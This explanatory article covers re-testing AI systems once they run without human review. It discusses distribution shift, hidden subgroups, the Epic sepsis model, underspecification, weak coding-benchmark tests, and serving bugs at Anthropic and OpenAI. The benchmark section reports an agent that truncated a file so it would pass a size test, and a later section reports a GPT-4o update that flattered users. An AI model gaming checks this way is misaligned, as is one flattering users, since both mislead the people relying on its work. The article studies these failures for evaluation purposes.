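# How automated AI systems are re-tested after they are trusted to run without human review

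## What changes when a system runs without human review

Organisations often have people check an AI system's outputs at first. For example, a physician approves each prescription renewal that a program recommends, or a claims handler signs off each payment. If the results look good, the organisation may later stop checking each output. Graduation is the decision to stop, and an unattended system is one that has graduated and now runs without case-by-case review. Re-testing checks whether the grounds for that decision still hold. It is needed both for predictive models, such as a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and for language-model agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, send messages or move money.

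### Graduation as a decision on evidence

The simplest graduation decision consists of a score, a threshold the organisation chose beforehand, and a date. The score comes from a test set, a collection of cases with known answers or a grading rule. A grader (a person, a program or another AI model) decides whether each output is right. Organisations usually graduate a system on a held-out set, which developers keep out of training and tuning and draw from the same kind of cases they built the system for. An out-of-distribution set deliberately covers conditions the system was not built for, such as flood claims for a system developed on dry years. Testers can also score a slice, which is one subgroup of cases, such as those from one hospital or one type of customer. The record includes the date because the score describes one version of the system on cases collected up to that day.

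Some proposals instead take the evidence from supervised live work. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) divide an agent's work on one skill into windows of consecutive outputs and compute the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a reviewer had to correct. The agent can move up a tier only when the rate is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. Where a validated automatic scorer exists, a set proportion of outputs must also meet its quality threshold. A human must authorize every promotion on the record, but demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja, who work at Pheo, ran a small pilot of 40 to 60 prompts per arm, but it tested recovery from a change of topic, not the promotion rule. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, has similar tiers. Its top tier, at which agents merge and deploy code unattended, requires automatic revocation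 when performance regresses.

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before the next can begin. The pilot's plan lists physicians' rate of agreement with the AI among its benchmarks but sets no passing rate. Whoever judges the results must therefore choose the threshold, and the lack of a written standard makes it harder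 to hold the system to one later.

### What the reviewers were doing

When a system starts running without human review, reviewers no longer catch its errors before they do harm. A less obvious loss is that they also stop producing labels, the right answers used to score the system. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) assigns humans both jobs, validating outputs and giving corrective feedback.

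The Utah pilot gives an idea of how much human review can reveal about a system's performance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share that at least one of the two found appropriate rose to 97%, although the system's outputs had not changed. Physicians also called 31% of the system's clinical escalations overly cautious, an error that would hardly show up in a count of harmed patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none of the disagreements reported in the early months was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". All of these results depended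 on physicians reading the cases, but they were the company's own physicians, so the results are not independent. The state has begun its own review.

Once a system runs without human review of each case, people check far fewer of its decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. A review of 5–10% would cover only about 13 to 26 cases a month, even if it drew from all the requests.

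Weber and Taneja's correction rate has the same problem. In their top tier a human intervenes only when exceptions arise, so the rate reflects the errors somebody happened to notice rather than the share of outputs that are wrong. An agent's true error rate could double while recorded corrections stayed near zero, and the automatic scorer would have to detect the increase. Complaints are a poor substitute, since customers who are underpaid may write in but those who are overpaid probably will not. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, that true labels are often unavailable once a system is live. Teams then fall back on proxies, such as changes in the inputs or in the model's predictions.

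All this assumes that the reviewers were actually checking the system's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve proposals as a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the written policy allows. The evidence it calls for includes approval times and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also describes a direct test, in which testers plant materially wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Weber and Taneja concede that their own rule has the same weakness, since a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. An organisation that ends human review on the basis of inattentive reviewers' approvals loses little protection at first, because those reviewers were catching few errors. But its baseline overstates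 how well the system performed, which distorts later comparisons.

### A claims agent

PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* cites a World Economic Forum article which found that banks and insurers are moving from AI assistance towards AI with authority over transactions, although the reinsurer Swiss Re keeps the decisions with people. A hypothetical insurer making this move has an agent that settles 100,000 claims a month. The insurer let it run without human review after it settled 970 of 1,000 held-out claims correctly (97%).

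A different sample of 1,000 claims would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error for a score of 97% is 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 95.9% to 98.1%. If the insurer had set its threshold at 96%, the agent would have passed, but its true accuracy might still be slightly below 96%.

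At 97% accuracy, an agent handling 100,000 claims a month settles 3,000 of them wrongly, or roughly 1,900 to 4,100 with the margin of error included. The insurer accepted that error rate when it let the agent run without review, perhaps for good reason, since human handlers make mistakes too. But reviewers used to catch some of those errors, and now all of them reach customers. Any later test also has to distinguish a decline in accuracy from the 3,000 monthly errors that were there from the start.

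### When a held-out score carries over

Let *x* be a claim with its documents, and *y* the correct settlement. The held-out claims come from a distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of claim and correct settlement. The agent's score on them estimates the probability that it correctly settles a random claim from P. Live claims come from a distribution Q(x, y), and the estimate applies to them too if Q equals P. If Q differs, the score is still a sound estimate of performance on claims from P, but the insurer no longer receives that mix of claims.

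The margin of error covers only the chance variation in drawing 1,000 claims from P, so it offers no protection here. With 100,000 held-out claims the margin would shrink to about 0.1 points, but the insurer would know no more about Q. According to *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), developers deploy supervised learning models, which are trained on labelled examples, on the assumption that the two distributions are equal, and a model will most likely become ineffective when that assumption fails. "Most likely" is too strong as a general rule, because some changes do no damage and a shift towards easier claims would raise the agent's accuracy.

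Distribution shift is a change over time or place in the cases a system receives, or in what counts as the right answer. The joint distribution of cases x and right answers y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the standard classification, which sorts shifts by which factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

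In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes from P(x) to Q(x), while P(y | x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. For the claims agent, suppose the held-out set had 900 routine claims, of which the agent settled 891 correctly, and 100 storm-damage claims, of which it settled 79 correctly. A bad winter then raises storm damage from 10% of claims to 30%. The agent handles each kind as well as before, but its overall accuracy falls to 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 79% = 93%, and wrong settlements rise from 3,000 a month to 7,000. The insurer could have foreseen this drop by scoring storm claims separately, though only roughly, because a score from 100 claims has a margin of error of about 8 points.

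**Label shift** is a change in how common each right answer is. P(y) becomes Q(y), while P(x | y), the appearance of cases that share an answer, stays the same. A rise in fraud is one example, since the right answer to a fraudulent claim is refusal. Suppose the agent caught 10 of the 20 fraudulent claims among 1,000 held-out claims and made 20 errors on the honest ones. If fraud grows from 2% of claims to 6% and the fraudsters' methods stay the same, the agent pays 3,000 fraudulent claims a month instead of 1,000, and its total errors rise to about 4,900.

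**Concept drift**, also called concept shift, is a change in the right answer for the same input. P(x) stays the same, but P(y | x) becomes Q(y | x). Suppose that slow leaks make up 4% of claims and that the insurer stops covering them on 1 July. The mix of claims is the same in July as in June, and the agent keeps paying for slow leaks. Nearly 4,000 settlements a month that would have been right in June are now wrong, but a test set that still uses June's answers would count them all as correct.

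Authors use these terms differently. Naveed and colleagues apply "label drift" to a shift in the model's own predictions, which can change even when the true answers have not. In practice, the shifts also occur together. A storm, for example, brings more roof claims and probably more inflated ones. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) acknowledges that shifts occur together but covers only covariate shift.

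The distinction between the three shifts matters for re-testing because not all of them can be detected from the inputs alone. An insurer can detect covariate shift without correct answers by comparing this month's claims with the held-out claims. Label shift usually changes the inputs too, since a change in the mix of answers changes the mix of claims, but the effect may be hard to see when the growing group is small. Pure concept drift doesn't change the inputs, so comparing them can't reveal it, however large the sample. Someone has to supply new correct answers, as the reviewers did until graduation.

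### Where re-testing fits in monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an overview of the wider field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It defines the post-deployment period as beginning when a system enters at least partial operation. Monitoring is any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact directly with it during that period. It distinguishes six categories of monitoring, and the right-hand column below applies each to the claims agent.

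| Category | What it asks | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of claims settled correctly |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Outages and settlement times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output of high quality? | Whether claimants understand a refusal |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Forged documents that carry hidden instructions |
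| Compliance | Does it follow laws, rules and directives? | Whether refusals include the notices the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on access to insurance across a region |

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built the categories from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a literature review. One workshop had 33 federal attendees, a second had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people, including developers, deployers, evaluators and academics. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as staff followed citations and took suggestions from attendees. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result is a good record of what practitioners find difficult, but it includes no tests of monitoring methods and covers literature only up to June 2025.

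Re-testing an unattended system belongs to the first category, functionality. Rao and colleagues found that people in this category struggled more with how to measure than with what to measure. The difficulties they list include a lack of high-quality right answers, unclear baselines and thresholds, and detecting drift. They leave open the question of how often to test. A well-documented graduation partly solves the problem of baselines. The claims insurer knows that its agent scored 97%, on which claims and on what date, but it still lacks the right answers for this month's claims.

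The insurer repeatedly scores the agent on its test sets and sends a sample of live claims to a grader. It compares both results with those from when the agent was first trusted to run without review. A gap too large to be chance raises an alarm, and someone investigates and responds, for instance by repairing the agent or bringing back human reviewers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed version in which a human and an AI judge independently label each sampled conversation. In that system, an alarm can prompt an investigation of the human graders as well as the AI judge, and the audited cases go back into the test sets for the next round.

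## Why a fixed test set can pass a system that fails

The easiest way to re-test the claims agent is to run the 1,000 graduation claims through it again each month, since the insurer already has the right answers. But the agent can keep scoring 97% on those claims while it settles live claims badly. Hospitals and AI companies have run into several versions of this problem.

### New cases that the old set lacks

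Suppose the insurer begins to cover electric bicycles, and claims for them grow to 5% of the total. The agent settles only 60% of them correctly, but still settles 97% of other claims correctly. Its true accuracy is now 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 95.2%. The graduation set contains no electric bicycle claims, so the agent still scores 97% on it. Each month, the agent wrongly settles 2,000 of the 5,000 bicycle claims and 2,850 of the other 95,000, for a total of 4,850 errors, up from 3,000. If the insurer requires 96% accuracy, the agent no longer meets that threshold but still passes every re-test.

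Running the fixed test set more often would not help, because all the extra errors are on claims that the set leaves out. A fresh sample of 1,000 live claims would include about 50 bicycle claims, and the agent would get about 20 of them wrong. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm, because it falls by less than two points even though a customer with a damaged bicycle has a 40% chance of a wrong settlement. Counting live claims by type would reveal the bicycle claims, but not how well the agent handles them.

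Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT of an algorithm for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. STAT found that the algorithm's predictive value had dropped significantly over time. If the algorithm stayed the same, the patients, their records or the way hospitals identified sepsis must have changed.

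Such changes are harder to count when users can ask a system for anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. No new product or type of customer marked the change, so a company would have to read or classify conversations to notice it.

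### Averages that hide a weak slice

An average score can mislead even when the test set contains the difficult cases. The insurer could find its agent's weakness on storm damage by scoring those claims separately, but only if someone had recorded which claims involved it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term **hidden stratification** for data with unrecognised subgroups that may affect how well a model works. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. A test set with only that label gives one score for all of them, and that score mostly reflects the largest subgroups. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the small subgroups may matter most.

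The paper's most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a standard model for reading chest X-rays, which was trained on a public collection of 112,120 images. Many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

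The team measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated, rather than on the untreated patients whose lives were at risk.

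Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found similar gaps in two other tasks. The hip fracture results are given as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects.

| Task | Overall | A strong slice | A weak slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.94, chest drain present | 0.77, no chest drain |
| Bone and joint abnormalities (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.98, metal hardware | 0.76, degenerative disease |
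| Hip fracture (sensitivity) | 0.981 | 1.000, moderately displaced | 0.900, subtle |

The weak slices are not equally serious. According to the paper, the bone and joint result has little clinical importance, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent finding. The figure for subtle hip fractures is based on only 38 cases.

The paper tries three ways of finding hidden slices. Experts can list subgroups in advance and label the test set accordingly, but they will miss any they did not think of. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare one. A program can group similar cases and compare error rates between groups. On the chest X-rays, this produced a high-error group in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On the bone and joint images, it separated almost nothing.

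*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes splitting test data by recorded categories as the standard approach in medicine, but notes that this misses failures caused by features of the image signal that nobody enters in the clinical record. Automatic checks for unusual inputs do not catch all of these failures, because small differences in how a hospital takes its images can lower accuracy without triggering the checks.

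### The Epic sepsis model

The algorithm that STAT analysed came from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, and hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Clinicians see the alerts it raises, but when it raises no alert for a patient, nothing prompts anyone to check whether it should have.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used records from 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The team identified sepsis in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%), using criteria based on those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and on diagnostic codes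 combined with clinical signs.

The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the team studied, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an early warning is most useful. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

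The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 came largely from different definitions of a right answer. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. That is fair, but a hospital wants a warning before its clinicians suspect sepsis, and Epic's figure did not measure whether the model gave one.

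A later study at the same hospital found that the model did much worse when it was tested only on earlier data. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model's scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Using scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A blood culture order therefore played much the same part as the chest drain did in the X-rays. The 87% figure was high because it included many scores from after doctors had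 already acted.

Performance also differed between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for the reasons in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs in published external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

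In a statement, Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an alert can speed up treatment in an emergency department that has organised its work around it, even if the score ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital. The two studies measured different things, and neither result necessarily applies to another hospital.

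Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. It also held up much better than the old one when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

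The average still does not show how much hospitals differ. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a threshold copied from Emory would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The Michigan figures exclude the 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions that early. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model.

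### Equal scores from different models

The problem can come from training as well as from the test cases or their labels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process **underspecified** when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no basis for favouring one over another. An arbitrary detail, such as the random seed that fixes a model's starting values, can decide which model training produces.

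Underspecification differs from learning a misleading pattern in the data. The paper cites a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink would have been a useful cue for any model trained on those pictures, so all of them would probably fail in the same way without it. With underspecification, identically trained models fail by different amounts, and the held-out score doesn't show which one an organisation has received.

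D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard held-out set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard set gave little indication of its score on the pixelated versions.

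The same thing happened with ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again differing only in random starting values. Their performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (how closely estimated risk matches actual disease rates) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic that bought a new camera might get good or bad results depending on the random starting values.

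Later work supports the general point. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) warns that two training runs of the same medical imaging model can differ by a statistically significant amount, so researchers who compare single models need stronger evidence before they call one better. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reviews studies in which models of nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting predictions for the same person, and in which group fairness measures varied between training runs. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to reconcile such models by correcting outliers and local biases. These methods reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive, which suggests that some of it is avoidable.

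The insurer faces this problem whenever a supplier replaces the model. If the old and new agents each settle 970 of the 1,000 test claims correctly, their 30 errors might fall on the same claims or on entirely different ones. If none of the errors overlap, the agents disagree on 60 claims. At 100,000 claims a month, about 6,000 customers would get a different result under the new agent, with no change in the score. The insurer can check for this by comparing the two agents' answers claim by claim, which requires no new labels.

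Language-model agents can also have the same accuracy but differ in consistency. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 AI models three times on each of 53 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash and one setting of GPT-5.6 Luna both solved 55% of tasks on an average attempt. DeepSeek solved more tasks at least once (74% against 64%), while Luna solved slightly more on all three attempts (45% against 42%). These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of random seeds. But an unattended agent usually gets one attempt, and an organisation may reasonably prefer an agent that succeeds on the same tasks every time.

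### Tests that check too little

The sepsis model at least produced a number that hospitals could compare with a diagnosis. An agent's output may be a program, a report or a series of actions, and a grader usually checks only part of it. For example, most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the agent's changes to a program pass a list of tests that the benchmark's developers fixed in advance.

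In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether patches that passed their tests did what the tasks asked. In one case, the tests required a compressed file to be smaller than another file but didn't check that it would open. An agent cut the end off a valid file to make it small enough, and the file passed even though it was no longer a valid compressed file. Other agents made an honest mistake, overlooking a case that the tests didn't cover.

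In TESTJACK, an AI agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the patch might violate, and writes a new test for each suspected violation. To guard against mistaken tests, a test counts against the patch only if the patch fails it and the benchmark's own reference solution passes it. A second AI agent, which may not use the reference solution to infer requirements, must also agree that the task description calls for the tested behaviour, so that a patch isn't penalised merely for differing from the reference.

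The researchers applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks and found violations in 1,545 of them (34.4%). Counting those attempts as failures lowered the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Found to violate the task | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
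| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on one benchmark, DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 violations even though its developers had set out to avoid weak tests. In the other four benchmarks combined, 305 of 1,639 passing attempts (18.6%) still violated the task's requirements. AI agents made all the judgements about what each task required, so some may be wrong, although each finding comes with a test that anyone can rerun. The audit also covered only passing attempts, so it could not raise the score of an agent whose correct patch had failed an unfair test.

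Adding more fixed tests helped little. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared their method, TESTJACK, with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any agent's work. SWE-ABS caught 9.9% of the violations that the full audit had found. A reduced version of TESTJACK, which audits a few attempts in depth and reruns the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4%. But it also rejected many patches that the full audit had accepted, and only about half of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute this mismatch mainly to vague task descriptions.

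Williams and colleagues measured a related gap in SWE-Serve. Their tasks come from SGLang, a program that runs AI models and answers users' requests. In 19 of the tasks, some tests start a live server and send it requests as a user would. The researchers scored 627 patches with and without these end-to-end tests. The pass rate was 69.4% without them and 45.9% with them, so about a third of the patches that passed every other test failed in the running system. On a task to add support for the Gemma 4 model, 16 of 33 patches passed all the smaller tests but failed to serve the model correctly.

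Any additional test can lower a pass rate, so the researchers also checked whether end-to-end tests catch more faulty patches than other tests do. On the 12 tasks where this was possible, they randomly removed either end-to-end tests or an equal number of other tests. Removing end-to-end tests let about twice as many failing patches through (16.1 against 8.0 on average), but the resulting difference in pass rates was only 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.3. The study gives strong evidence that the smaller tests let faulty patches through, but weaker evidence that end-to-end tests catch more than an equal number of other tests would.

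The claims agent could pass in the same way. If the grader compares only the settlement amount with the right answer, it will mark a claim correct even when the agent pays the wrong person or pays twice. The 97% then measures only whether the amounts are right, so the insurer knows little about the rest of the agent's work.

### When the tested system is not the one in use

A test score applies to a whole system, which includes the model, the servers it runs on, and the harness (the software around the model, such as its prompts, tools, memory and settings). A change to the servers or the harness can make live answers worse even when the model stays the same, and testers who use different servers or a different harness may never see the problem. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

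The harness alone can shift a score by several points. In SWE-Serve, Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% of tasks with a simple general-purpose harness and 69.8% with Claude Code, a coding product made by the model's developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the general harness and with OpenAI's own Codex differed by only two points. Some of either gap could be chance, since the results come from three runs on 53 tasks.

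Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes outside the model that made its products worse. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, appeared in September 2025 and describes three overlapping bugs. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more of them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

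The errors affected some users more than others, because a person whose request went to the wrong server was likely to reach the same server with follow-up questions. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing, so the complaints were confusing and contradictory.

The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes caused Claude to produce characters or words that made no sense in context, such as Thai script in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected three models, each for between a few days and just over a week, until engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

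The third bug came from an attempted repair. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU system occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that they thought fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. Without it, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and groupings of requests. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, and later reversed it for two other models that might have been affected.

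Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. It normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The company admits that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

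In its first few weeks, the fault would have been hard to detect from any average score. Misrouting affected only 0.8% of requests, so it could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.1-point margin of error on a 1,000-case set. If all the test requests had gone to the right servers, the test would have shown no fault at all. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

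Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about another decline in quality to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The programming interface that other developers use to access the models directly was unaffected, so anyone re-testing the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In this case, its tests had detected the loss, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It restored the earlier setting on 7 April.

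The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

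The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that Claude Code gives the model before the user's request. It limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

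Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But they are unflattering enough to be credible on the main point, that a well-resourced developer ran many tests and still learned of these failures from its users. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt.

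### Failures that nobody tests for

A narrow set of tests missed the harm caused by the prompt instruction, but a broader existing set could detect it. OpenAI had no test that could detect the harm from its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

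OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

The new version did well on OpenAI's test sets, including those on behaviour. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, and it chose to release it.

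The user trial was not fully independent of the training, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just been added to the training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the trial. The expert testers were the ones who noticed something, and theirs was the only check described that didn't depend on users' approval or on an existing test set.

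OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem surfaced much faster than Anthropic's routing error had, probably because the update reached all users rather than a small fraction of requests. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and may block a release over a behavioural problem even when its metrics are good.

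### What fixed sets still do well

A fixed test set is still useful for comparing versions of a system precisely. The cases and the grading stay the same, so a change in the score must come from the system or from chance. Suppose a new claims agent gets 18 of the 1,000 claims wrong that the old one got right, and gets 3 right that the old one got wrong. Its score falls from 97% to 95.5%. Because both agents handled the same claims, the 95% margin of error on this 1.5-point fall is about 0.9 points. If the insurer had tested the agents on separate samples of 1,000 claims, the margin would have been about 1.7 points, and it could not have ruled out chance.

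Anthropic found the harmful prompt instruction through a comparison of this kind, running the same evaluations with and without each line of the prompt. The fixed test set exposed the problem once it was broad enough. Such comparisons depend on keeping the test cases out of the training data and not tuning the system to them.

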